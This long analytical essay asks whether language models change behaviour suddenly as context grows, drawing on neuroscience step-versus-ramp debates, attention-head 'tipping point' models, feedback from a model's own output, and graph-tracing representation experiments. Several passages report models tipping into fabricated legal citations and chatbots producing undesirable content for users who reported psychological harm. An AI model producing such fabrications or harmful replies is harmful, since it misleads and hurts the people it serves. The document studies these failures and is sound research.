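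In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* (2016), Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair because the step model could place its jump at any time, while the ramp model had to start at a fixed time on every trial. They also pointed to experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each carrying some evidence. The neurons gave a graded response to each shape, and later shapes had as much effect as earlier ones. If many neurons had already made their one jump, the later shapes should have had less effect. Latimer and colleagues replied that they had not made the extrapolations the comment addressed.

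Both sides have since gained support. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski et al. (2019) gave the ramp model a nonlinear output, which let it account for about as many neurons as the step model. For many neurons, the fitted ramp was so noisy that the two models were hard to tell apart. Steinemann, Stine, Shadlen and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 neurons at once in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*. On single trials, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity wandered as it rose, and its variance grew over time much as it would if noise were accumulating. In rats, by contrast, *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* reports a rapid, coordinated change in activity when the animal commits to a choice, at times that vary widely between trials.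 The paper's model produces both ramping and stepping neurons.

For language models, the objection by Shadlen and colleagues means that researchers should compare a step model with gradual curves whose starting points and rates can differ between contexts. Otherwise, ordinary variation between contexts will count as evidence for steps. The problem is otherwise easier than in neuroscience, because an experimenter with access to a language model's logits can calculate the probability at every N without sampling noise, whereas neuroscientists have to infer a hidden firing rate from scattered spikes.

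The variance test also applies here. If examples shift a context's log-odds independently and by uneven amounts, the variance across contexts should grow in proportion to N and keep growing after N*. If each context's log-odds instead step once between two fixed levels, the variance should peak near N* and fall as the last contexts switch. In the first case, the variance would grow more slowly if later examples had less effect, but it would not fall.

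### The two-cluster test

If behavior steps between two levels, contexts near N* should also fall into two clusters, just as representations would if the model had two distinct internal states. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines such clusters across training runs. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. A random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At some sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded.

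Because exact match might have created this split, the researchers also used a continuous error score: the loss on the token the model predicted worst in each answer, averaged over answers. The two clusters remained. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when success became more common than failure. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough at a size that depended on the random seed.

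The paper reports a similar split in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers reset its final layers in 80 different ways and trained each version further on text that was 10% multiple-choice exam questions. The resulting models formed two clusters. One had near-zero accuracy because its models did not answer in the right format, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the log loss on the exam questions. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. The loss on the training text had only one peak, so the clusters were not just general variation between runs. However, they partly reflected whether a model had learned the answer format.

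A similar experiment on context length would use one fixed model and several hundred contexts of equal length, built from the same kind of examples and ending in the same question. The experimenter would record the log-odds in each context, run a dip test, and repeat this at several lengths around N*. If the log-odds changed in steps, the two clusters would stay in place as contexts moved between them. The earlier example with two rates of accumulation also has two clusters, but they drift apart, from log-odds of −3 and −1 at N = 20 to −1 and +5 at N = 60.

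The test has to use log-odds because the sigmoid can create clusters by itself. If log-odds follow a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation above about 1.4, the probabilities have two peaks, one toward each end of the scale. The uneven examples described above, with a standard deviation of 1.9, would look like two clusters on a plot of probabilities even though their log-odds have a single peak.

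Context length has one advantage over model size in such a test. A context of 41 examples can contain all of a context of 40, so an experimenter can follow one context as it grows and count how many added examples it takes to move from the lower cluster to the upper one. Nobody can follow a single run this way as model size increases, because sharing a random seed does not make two networks of different sizes meaningfully related.

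## When the model's own output becomes part of its context

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter usually supplied the whole context. In ordinary use, a model generates part of its own context, because each new token is added to the text it uses to predict the next one. An argmax over the model's output probabilities affects only the score in a benchmark, but in greedy decoding it determines which token enters the context. A tiny change in those probabilities can therefore change everything the model generates afterward.

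In a series of papers since 2025, Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have studied how such text tips from good to bad.

### An attention head that writes text

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, reduce the network to a single attention head. The model's vocabulary is a handful of content types, each with a fixed vector. Their later papers label these types A (neutral text), B (acceptable output), C (any other content) and D (bad output). Like any attention head, this one weights every token so far, including the latest, by a softmax of each token's dot product with the latest token. The weighted average of the tokens' vectors is the context vector, v. Each content type's score is its dot product with v, and the model adds the highest-scoring type to the text.

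D overtakes B when v·D = v·B, which is the same as

v·(D − B) = 0

To find when this happens, suppose the text consists of m tokens P₁ to P_m, none of them B, followed by n copies of B. The latest token is B, so each earlier token P_i has a weight proportional to exp(P_i·B), and each B has a weight proportional to exp(B·B). The softmax divides all the weights by the same total, which cancels when the gap is zero. The condition becomes

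Σ exp(P_i·B) P_i·(D − B) + n exp(B·B) B·(D − B) = 0

and solving for n gives

n* = Σ exp(P_i·B) P_i·(B − D) / [exp(B·B) B·(D − B)]

The number of B outputs before the first D is n* rounded up, so the transition point N* is at a context length of m + n* tokens.

A delayed switch requires the earlier text to favor B and B·D to be larger than B·B, so that a context made of B favors D. This is possible because a dot product grows with the length of a vector, and D may be longer than B. As acceptable outputs accumulate, they cause the switch to bad output by moving v toward B and the score gap v·(D − B) toward the positive number B·(D − B).

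### From A to B to D

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, work through an example based on a real court case, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. A stands for undisputed facts, C for an unsettled legal question, B for valid legal reasoning and D for fabricated citations. The vectors are simplified values for illustration:

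A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), C = (−0.2, −0.2), D = (0.9, 0.5)

The prompt is A, C, C, A. The table gives the scores around each switch, including some that are not in the paper but can be calculated from the same vectors. C always scores too low to be chosen.

| Text so far | Score of A | Score of B | Score of D | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C C A | 0.1331 | 0.1122 | −0.0021 | A |
| A C C A A | 0.1589 | 0.1581 | 0.0447 | A |
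| A C C A A A | 0.1754 | 0.1874 | 0.0746 | B |
| A C C A A A and five Bs | 0.2622 | 0.4528 | 0.4496 | B |
| A C C A A A and six Bs | 0.2681 | 0.4719 | 0.4772 | D |

At the first switch, A goes from leading B by 0.0008 to trailing it by 0.0120. At the second, D goes from trailing B by 0.0031 to leading it by 0.0054. The formula gives 5.34 for the second switch, which rounds up to the six Bs in the table. In this arithmetic, the score gap passes through zero at an ordinary pace, and choosing the maximum produces the switch. *Jekyll-and-Hyde* instead describes the head's attention as spreading so thin that it suddenly snaps.

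Restrepo and colleagues call the unsettled question the main destabilizing element, but in their example it has a stabilizing effect. C·(D − B) is negative, so each C shifts the output toward B and away from D. If we remove both Cs, the prompt is A, A, and the same rule produces B, B, D, so the bad output D comes after only two acceptable ones.

### How the first bad output changes the rest

The table shows the gap, v·(D − B), both when the head's own choices enter the context and when an experimenter overrides them and appends B every time.

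| Outputs after A C C A A A | Gap if every output is B | Gap if the highest score wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0138 | −0.0138 |
| 5 | −0.0031 | −0.0031 |
| 6 | +0.0054 | +0.0054 |
| 7 | +0.0123 | +0.0574 |
| 8 | +0.0180 | +0.0906 |

In the forced text, the gap rises smoothly and at a slowing rate, but in the free text it jumps as soon as the first D enters the context. That D raises the gap by 0.052, while another B would have raised it by 0.007. The switch therefore begins as an effect of a threshold readout and then causes a real change in the model's internal state. The jump in the gap comes one step after the switch, but someone who looked only at the free text might conclude that the jump caused it.

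### Random sampling

The calculations so far assume greedy decoding. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, acknowledge that a higher sampling temperature broadens the transition. The legal example shows by how much. If the software divides the scores by a temperature of 1 and draws from the resulting softmax, the chance of D against B is 49.9% after five Bs and 50.1% after six, so there is no visible switch. At a temperature of 0.01, the chance rises from 42% to 63%. (The scores in this example are tiny, so these temperatures do not correspond to a chatbot's settings.)

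Feedback can restore an abrupt switch within a single run. At a temperature of 0.01, D trails by 0.072 right after the first B and has only a 0.07% chance of being sampled. If D is sampled anyway, it leads by 0.037 at the next step and will almost certainly follow again. About three quarters of runs would produce their first D after four, five or six Bs, and nearly all would then continue with D. Each run would contain a lasting switch, but the share of D averaged over many runs would rise gradually.

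Real models behave less neatly. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) gave models prompts about a flat Earth and raised the temperature. Pythia-12B's output went from repetition through intermittent and complex patterns to noise, while Llama-3.1-70B returned to repetition at temperatures of about 0.3 to 0.4. Johnson and Huo grouped sentences by shared strings of letters, so the experiment measures repetition, not whether the text is true.

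### Tests on language models

In the paper on competition for attention, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They used three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and a factual question as a control. The loaded questions gave 18 combinations of model and prompt. For each question, they built B and D by averaging the model's second-to-last-layer vectors over six phrases of each kind. They then let the model generate one token and took the dot products of the lengthened text's average vector with B and D. If the dot product with D was at least as large as the one with B, they predicted an immediate switch. Otherwise, they used the formula.

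They excluded two cases in which the dot products were nearly equal. In 15 of the other 16, they correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed. If the two excluded cases are counted, the result is 16 of 18.

Getting 16 of 18 cases right is only weak support for the theory. Johnson and Huo report that always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases, or 72%. A method with that success rate would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, even if the cases were independent. They aren't, because the same three questions recur across related models. Only five cases involved a delayed switch, which is the phenomenon the theory was meant to explain.

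The test is also partly circular. Johnson and Huo recorded a switch at the first generated token where the text's dot product with D was at least as large as its dot product with B. They used the same comparison after the same token to predict an immediate switch, so those predictions were correct by definition and only predictions of a delayed switch could have failed.

A second check avoids this problem by using labels that don't depend on the vectors, which makes it better evidence. The models wrote 300 tokens for each question, and Anthropic's Claude and human readers labeled every sentence as good or bad. In 16 of the 18 cases, the labels agreed with the vectors about whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which has nearly the same words as "The Earth is flat". However, "bad" included off-topic and degenerate text, so a small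 model that merely rambled would also count as having tipped.

*Fusion-fission forecasts* adds Pythia-12B, a larger model, and reports 19 correct predictions out of 21, or 18 out of 19 excluding the two near-ties. The paper uses the same rule for immediate predictions, so the circularity remains.

### How much of a real network the model captures

The condition v·(D − B) = 0 applies beyond the simplified head. In a full transformer, each token's logit is essentially the dot product of the final vector and that token's column in the output matrix. One token therefore overtakes another exactly when the final vector's dot product with the difference between their columns is zero, whatever the earlier layers did. The tests mostly concern this condition, applied to averages of phrases one layer earlier. The formula for n* is a much stronger claim because it assumes that attention works as it does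 in the simplified head.

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the calculation to many layers, but they leave out layer normalization and the MLPs and replace the learned matrices with the identity. In this version, each layer retains more of the original prompt, which delays the switch. They also tested GPT-2 without its MLPs, and then without normalization as well. Both times the model still fell into repetition, though the words changed. Attention alone can therefore produce a switch to repetition, but these results don't show that it causes a switch from true statements to false ones.

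*Fusion-fission forecasts* passes the simplified vectors through one full transformer block, once with each of 50 random sets of weights. The switch came at step 5 in 40 of the 50 runs, compared with step 4 for attention alone. But the random attention matrices were made by adding a little noise to the simple ones, and training may produce very different matrices.

Another difficulty is that the simplified head has fixed vectors from the start, while Johnson and Huo found that a real model's first-layer vectors gave wrong predictions. In Pythia-12B, the gap on the flat-Earth question slightly favored the acceptable answer in the early layers, then changed sign and grew to 405 times its early size. Much of the network's computation happens before the formula applies. The *PNAS Nexus* abstract of *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) compares their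 account to a paper plane, which cannot capture all the details of modern aviation. The account is a useful example of how smooth scores can produce a lasting switch, but the evidence does not yet support using n* to forecast one.

### Evidence for feedback in real models

The case for feedback itself is much stronger, because researchers can edit a model's earlier output and measure what follows. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) did this in 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong fixed the model's first answer as Yes in one copy and No in another, then compared the log-odds of Yes on the second question. The copies differed only in that one-token answer, so it must have caused any difference in the log-odds.

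The first answer shifted the second, and most of the effect passed through a single direction in the model's representations. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. But feedback did not always reinforce the earlier answer. In one Qwen model, a step along this direction pushed the second answer the opposite way for 96% of questions, whereas in the published example of the simplified head, a D always makes another D more likely.

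*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates the effect of earlier errors from that of context length by controlling the share of wrong answers in a model's history. Accuracy at the 100th turn fell as that share rose. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues found that failed attempts in the context reduced performance by 10–20% across 11 models, and that later attempts contained similar errors.

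A single error can cause lasting feedback of the kind in the simplified head, but often does not. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in the written reasoning of models that had originally answered correctly, then had them continue from that step. The error led to a wrong answer in 43% of cases under rule-based scoring, and in 28% after a model acting as judge corrected the scoring. In the rest, the models corrected the error or reached the right answer without mentioning it.

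Records of real conversations are harder to interpret. *Fusion-fission forecasts* analyzes 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. A larger share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation predicted more of it in the next reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7, while the length of the conversation made almost no difference. This is consistent with feedback from the model's own output, but a user who keeps returning to a harmful subject could produce the same pattern.

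### Replaying a fixed transcript

To separate the readout from the feedback, an experimenter can replay a fixed text and measure the model's probabilities without letting its choices enter the context. Studies of internal probes also replay conversations, but here the aim is to control what the model reads. The test has three steps:

1. Save a response that switches from acceptable to bad content, and cut it just before the first bad sentence.
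2. Feed the acceptable part back to the model one sentence at a time. At each point, record the log-odds of a fixed bad continuation against a fixed acceptable one, but add neither to the context.
3. Make two copies at the cut. Add a bad sentence to one and an acceptable sentence of similar length to the other, then record the same log-odds again.

If the log-odds approach zero gradually in the second step, the abrupt switch came from the choice of output. If they jump before any bad sentence appears, feedback from bad output cannot be the cause, and the experimenter should look for an internal reorganization or an unusually informative sentence. The difference between the two copies in the third step measures the feedback. Replaying the whole response, including the bad sentences, would mix these effects, because the log-odds would jump after the first bad sentence even if they had risen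 smoothly until then.

The forking-paths experiments by Bigelow and colleagues let the model finish its answer after each alternative token, so they measure the token's full consequences, including feedback from everything the model writes after it. In their example, writing that the current year is 2021 leads the model to name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, while writing 2024 leads it to name King Charles. To measure the readout alone, the experimenter has to record the probabilities before the model continues.

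Forced text also has a drawback, because the model might never have written the acceptable sentence that the experimenter adds after the cut, and it may respond differently to text to which it assigns low probability. Using several sentences to which the model assigns fairly high probability would reduce this problem, and repeating the test with different wordings would show how much the measured feedback depends on the sentence chosen.

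## The graph-tracing experiments: do representations reorganize suddenly?

Park and colleagues devised the graph-tracing task to test whether a prompt can give familiar words a new role inside a model, and they base their claim that representations reorganize suddenly on it. The experimenter writes the whole prompt, so feedback from the model's own output cannot cause a jump.

### Words on a hidden graph

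A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, including "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a 4×4 grid, with edges between horizontal and vertical neighbors. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbor, and listed the words they visited. The prompt is only this list: apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera and so on. To continue it correctly, the model has to name a neighbor of the last word. The researchers also used a hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice and a ring. For the ring, they listed random pairs of neighbors instead of taking a walk.

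For each word, they averaged its Llama-3.1-8B vectors at a given layer over the last 50 tokens, and plotted the averages on the top two principal components. They show these plots for the grid at 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. By 1,400 tokens, the 16 points at layer 26 form a recognizable grid, though its outer parts look squeezed. On a ring of fruits and vegetables, "apple" and "orange" lay close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides around layer 26, as the ring required.

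Other researchers reproduced the grid in the same model in the ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, on both grids and straight lines of words. The structure is therefore well established, but three snapshots cannot show how suddenly it appears.

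### Dirichlet energy

To follow the change at every length, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the representations of neighboring nodes:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average representation of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when the representations of neighbors lie close together. The formula counts every edge twice, but the example below counts each edge once.

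Suppose a graph links three words in a row, apple–car–bird, and each representation is a single number. If apple is at 0, car at 4 and bird at 1, the energy is 4² + 3² = 25. If the words are in the order of the graph, at 0, 2 and 4, the energy is 2² + 2² = 8.

| Arrangement | Apple, car, bird | Energy | Energy divided by the total over all pairs | Correlation with distance in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
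| Out of order | 0, 4, 1 | 25 | 0.96 | −0.94 |
| Out of order, shrunk tenfold | 0, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.96 | −0.94 |
| In order | 0, 2, 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| All in one place | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The last row is the trivial minimum, where a model that gave every word the same representation would have an energy of zero without having learned anything about the graph. Park and colleagues rule this out because the energy never reaches zero, the words stay distinct in the plots, and the model predicts neighbors well. These findings exclude a complete collapse, but not the partial one in the second row, where the energy falls a hundredfold and the order is still wrong.

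They therefore repeated the measurement after standardizing the representations (subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread), so that uniform shrinking would have no effect. They describe the results as similar but noisier, though the plots' axes suggest a larger difference. For Llama-3.1-8B on the grid, the energy axis runs from 0.01 to 0.05 before standardization and from 0.09 to 0.13 after it. For the ring, it runs from 0.02 to 0.10 before and from 0.205 to 0.235 after. The energy could thus have fallen by about four fifths in the original plots, but only by about a third (grid) or an eighth (ring) in the standardized ones. Much of the original fall seems to come from the representations of all the words moving closer together, whether or not the words are neighbors.

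The last two columns of the table show Lepori and colleagues' stricter measures. They divided the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, and correlated distances between representations with distances in the graph. Both measures generally improved with context, so their replication does not depend on the distances between representations shrinking overall. In some combinations of model and graph, however, the structure formed early and then degraded, which we would not expect from a one-way switch to a new state.

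*Belief or Circuitry?* reports a less favorable result for Llama-3.1-8B. It divides the energy by the overall spread of the representations and finds 0.785 at short context and 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076 on the later figure. The paper takes this as a sign that geometry and behavior change together, but lower values mean a better fit, and the value rose by less than the uncertainty. For a 16-node ring, an arrangement unrelated to the graph would average about 1.07, so neighbors were closer than expected by chance at both lengths. They did not get measurably closer as context grew, even though the ring became much clearer in the two-component plot.

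### The case for a real transition

Park and colleagues measured rule-following accuracy, which they define as the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. If the graph contains apple–car–bird and the last word is "car", they add the probabilities of "apple" and "bird". This accuracy rose slowly at first and then, past a certain context length, much faster. An argmax cannot have caused the change, because the measure doesn't select the most likely word. But the measure is a probability, so steadily rising log-odds could produce a slow start followed by a fast climb.

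They also checked whether the model might simply be repeating transitions it had already seen. If the current word has appeared before, the word that followed it then must be a neighbor, so repeating it is always correct. For a graph with K nodes, they estimate the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in a context of N tokens as

1 − ((K − 1)/K)^N

With K = 16 nodes and N = 16 tokens, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once is 1 − (15/16)^16, or about 0.64. Park and colleagues also considered a model that must see a word twice before it can copy. Subtracting the chance of exactly one appearance, N(1/K)((K − 1)/K)^(N−1), leaves about 0.26. Neither curve matched the model's accuracy on a 50-node ring or a 25-node grid, and they conclude that memorization cannot explain the results.

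The comparison rules out only perfect copying. For the 16-node grid, their fit places the break at about 26 examples. By then a perfect copier would be right 81% of the time if it needed to have seen the current word once before, and 48% if it needed to have seen it twice, while the model's accuracy was only starting to rise steeply. The formula understates how well copying would work because it treats words as independent draws, whereas a random walk often returns to a word it has just left. On this grid, when the context holds two earlier words, the current word is one of them about a third of the time, while the formula gives 12%.

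So the model seems to do worse than a perfect copier. On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 nodes, Park and colleagues found that accuracy was generally below both curves, which they take as a hint of a different process. But an induction circuit that copies unreliably until a transition has appeared several times would also have accuracy below both curves.

One experiment suggests that the model does something more robust than repeat any earlier transition. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, replaced 1% of the steps in a walk with jumps to random words. The model gradually stopped predicting these jumps, and in long contexts its predictions always followed the graph. A model that copied a random earlier successor of the current word would keep making mistakes, but copying the most frequent successors could still explain the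 result.

The order of events is the best argument that the representations matter. Park and colleagues report that energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy begins to climb quickly, in five models and on all three kinds of graph. One would expect this order if the model has to arrange the words before it can predict neighbors.

The break also moves to longer contexts as the graph grows, following a power law in the number of nodes. This regularity makes it unlikely that the break is a quirk of one graph, but copying would also produce a power law, with an exponent of 1. The formula depends almost entirely on N/K, so a perfect copier reaches 64% at about 16 tokens with 16 nodes and at about 372 tokens with 361 nodes. Only an exponent clearly different from 1 would count against this simple form of copying.

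### The percolation hypothesis

Park and colleagues use percolation theory, the mathematics of how connections spread through a network, to explain why a break should occur. In bond percolation, edges are added at random between unconnected nodes. At first they form many small clusters. Past a critical fraction of edges (one half for a very large square grid), a single cluster extends across much of the network. The size of the largest cluster grows continuously from zero, but its growth rate changes abruptly at the critical point, as in a second-order phase transition.

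A theorem in the same paper provides the link to representations. If each node is given a number and the overall size of the numbers is fixed, the assignment with the lowest energy gives every node the same number. The two assignments with the next-lowest energy, chosen to be independent of the first and of each other, vary slowly across the graph, and using them as coordinates usually draws a good picture of it. According to the theorem, if the representations minimize energy without collapsing, their top principal components will be exactly these coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match was close for the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.95 (1 would be perfect), and looser for the hexagonal lattice, at about 0.75.

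If the graph is in separate pieces, however, assigning one number to each piece gives zero energy, so the top components show only which piece a word belongs to. A picture of the whole graph can appear only once the edges seen so far have joined most of the words, which is when percolation theory predicts a transition.

Park and colleagues call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, so finite-size effects are probably large, and they say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100.

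The comparison to percolation has another difficulty besides size. A random walk moves along edges, so the edges it has used always form a single connected piece. On the grid, that piece grows as the walk reaches new words, but there are never separate clusters that could merge as they do in percolation.

The ring does allow separate clusters, because its prompts consist of random pairs. But a ring missing two edges splits into two pieces, so a cluster covering most of a large ring needs nearly every edge. On the 10-node ring, the fitted break comes at about 13 examples. If each example is one pair, about 74% of the edges have appeared by then, typically leaving two or three missing. In a ring this small, the largest piece may still contain half the nodes.

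The 1,000-node ring is harder to explain by percolation. The labels on its context axis include 10 and 100 but not 1,000, so the plotted prompts appear to stop before 1,000 examples. Even 1,000 random pairs would leave about 370 edges unseen, splitting the ring into pieces of fewer than three nodes on average. Yet Park and colleagues report an abrupt change for rings of every size. Something other than percolation must cause the break there, and it could also cause the breaks on the smaller graphs.

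### How sudden is the change?

The paper's descriptions differ. The abstract describes a "sudden re-organization" of representations, but the caption to the main plot of energy and accuracy describes the model as one that "continuously develops" its representation of the task. Captions in the appendix describe an "abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance, while the main text compares the break to a second-order transition, in which the quantity itself does not jump. The fitted curves match this last description, since they are two straight segments that meet and only the slope changes abruptly.

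Park and colleagues fitted those segments on a logarithmic context axis, where even a slowing curve can seem to speed up. The memorization formula for 16 nodes is a good test because its behavior is known exactly:

| N | Accuracy of a perfect copier | Gain since the previous row (percentage points) | Gain per added token (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | – | – |
| 2 | 12% | 6 | 5.9 |
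| 4 | 23% | 11 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 40% | 18 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 64% | 24 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 87% | 23 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 98% | 11 | 0.35 |

On the logarithmic axis, this curve is shallow at first and steepens until N is about 16, even though each added token contributes less than the one before.

A real corner in the curve would appear on both logarithmic and linear axes. If the slope on the logarithmic axis suddenly quadrupled at N = 26, the gain per token would also quadruple there. Even then, each token around N = 5 would have added more than each token just after the break, so "slow" and "fast" would describe the plot better than they describe the model. The important question is whether the corner is real or the fit has imposed it on a smooth bend. Park and colleagues say that the two segments locate the transition fairly well, but they compare the fit only with the copying curves, not with a smooth curve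 that has as many adjustable parameters.

A suitable smooth curve exists. *Belief or Circuitry?* adapts the formula of Bigelow and colleagues to graph tracing by adding a floor p₀ and a ceiling q:

accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) · sigmoid(b + γN^(1−α))

With the floor estimated separately, the curve has four parameters to fit, the same number as two joined segments. The paper does not test the curve against the segments, so it does not settle whether there is a corner. But it uses the first 100 tokens to estimate accuracy before the transition, and it places the midpoint for a 16-node graph near 200 tokens. For the same model and a grid of the same size, Park and colleagues put the transition at about 26 tokens. Both figures can be right, because 26 tokens is the start of the climb and 200 is its middle. In the reproduction by ICLR Blogposts, accuracy on the 16-node grid reached about 0.90 after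 roughly 1,000 tokens. If these experiments are comparable, the climb takes hundreds of tokens, many times the length at which it begins, so the transition is gradual when judged by its width.

Park and colleagues tested 16 grids with 16 to 361 nodes and 11 rings with 10 to 1,000, and they report how the break moves as graphs grow. Their data could probably also answer the separate question of whether the change sharpens with size. If the slope after the break became steeper on the logarithmic axis as graphs grew, the transition would be narrowing relative to N*, as a sharp threshold requires. Perfect copying would leave that slope almost unchanged.

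Two gradual processes can also create two phases. A model that has learned which 16 words occur, but not which are neighbors, would spread its probability over all of them and score about 19% on the grid. It might learn the vocabulary at one rate and the transitions at another, which would bend the curve where learning the transitions starts to drive most of the improvement. This cannot explain the break on large graphs, because a model that knew only the vocabulary of a 361-node grid would score about 1%.

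The averaging may explain the early minimum in energy. Park and colleagues ran as many prompts as the graph has nodes, each starting at a different word, and averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens, or over the whole prompt if it was shorter. With prompts of N tokens, each word's average therefore combines about N vectors up to N = 50, and about 50 for longer prompts. Averaging more vectors removes more of the random variation between occurrences of a word, which brings the averages closer together.

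To estimate the size of this effect, suppose two words have fixed representations a squared distance of 1 apart, and individual occurrences scatter around them with a variance of 4. The expected squared distance between averages of m occurrences is then 1 + 8/m. It falls from 9 at N = 1 to 1.8 at N = 10 and 1.16 at N = 50, where it levels off. Standardizing removes most of this effect, which may be why the standardized energy varied so much less. The calculation shows that energy could level off early for every model and graph without any reorganization. It does not show that averaging caused the observed order of events, because the real scatter could be smaller than in this example.

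The blogger jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, also criticizes the window because the number of vectors in each average varies. Averaging only the last four occurrences of each word gave more stable plots. Computing the energy from these averages, starting once every word has appeared four times, would test whether the energy still reaches its minimum before accuracy climbs.

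Theory does not predict a critical context length either. Yang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original experiments, analyze a simplified transformer reading a random walk. They prove that, at each layer, the vector for a word at position k lies within γ/√k of a limit that depends only on the word, where γ is a constant. Quadrupling the context halves this maximum distance, whatever the starting length. In their account, the representations gradually lose components that differ sharply between neighbors in the graph and keep those that vary slowly across it. Energy falls but does not reach zero, and they argue that the process causes this fall rather than the reverse.

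This is an upper limit, so the actual distance could still drop suddenly below it. The proof also assumes certain attention patterns, which account for more than 70% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B. If those patterns changed abruptly at some context length, the theorem would not predict it.

### The top two components as a threshold readout

The pictures of emerging grids and rings raise a different problem. A two-component plot shows only the two directions with the most variance, so a structure appears only once its variance ranks high enough, and the plot doesn't show how strong each structure is.

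Suppose the representations contain an old structure, based on the words' ordinary meanings, and a new one, based on the graph. The old structure's variance stays at 4, while the new structure's variance grows steadily from 1 to 6. The two structures lie at right angles and are uncorrelated.

| N | Variance of the old structure | Variance of the new structure | New structure's share | Leading component |
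|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 20% | old |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 33% | old |
| 400 | 4 | 3 | 43% | old |
| 600 | 4 | 4 | 50% | tie |
| 800 | 4 | 5 | 56% | new |
| 1,000 | 4 | 6 | 60% | new |

Every token adds the same 0.005 to the variance of the new structure, yet the leading component switches abruptly from the old structure to the new one at N = 600. A ring has equal variance in two directions, so if both structures were rings with these variances in each direction, the entire two-component plot would change at that point. If the structures were slightly correlated, the leading component would rotate quickly instead of switching in one step. With a covariance of 0.2, it would be 11 degrees from the old direction at N = 400, 45 degrees at N = 600 and 79 degrees at N = 800.

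An experiment with the days of the week shows that this ranking matters. Models already arrange the days in a circle in their usual order. Park and colleagues shuffled the days around a new ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of new neighbors. At layer 21, the top two components still showed the days in their usual order, and lines drawn between the new neighbors crossed the circle to form a star. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, where the energy also decreased.

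The model's answers still changed. At first it predicted days according to the ordinary week, but that tendency dropped quickly and then faded slowly as predictions that followed the new order took over. The plot uses a linear axis that runs to 800 examples, so a logarithmic scale did not create the transition. Anyone who looked only at the top two components would have missed the new structure and concluded that the representations had not reorganized, even though the model was following the new order.

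The days of the week are an extreme case because their usual order is so familiar, but the ranking of components affects other graphs too. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the ring of unrelated words appeared in the second and third components. *Belief or Circuitry?* mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When each graph supplied half the text, both structures were present after 1,400 tokens, in directions at right angles. A small change in the mixture could then determine which one a two-component plot shows.

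ICLR Blogposts does not explain why the grid becomes clearly visible so late, when the attention heads to which it attributes the grid are active from the first tokens. Ranking may also help explain this delay. A structure that grew from the start would stay hidden until its variance exceeded that of the words' ordinary meanings. An experimenter could test this by measuring the variance along directions fixed in advance, such as the coordinates that the theorem derives from the graph. Yang and colleagues have already tracked representations along such directions from layer to layer. Repeating the measurement from token to token would show how quickly the structure grows, whatever its rank.

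## Whether the reorganized representations drive the behavior

Park and colleagues concluded that the new arrangement of the word representations allows the model to do the task. Their evidence was that energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy climbed. This order of events cannot establish their conclusion, because a single process could produce both the arrangement and the predictions but affect the arrangement first.

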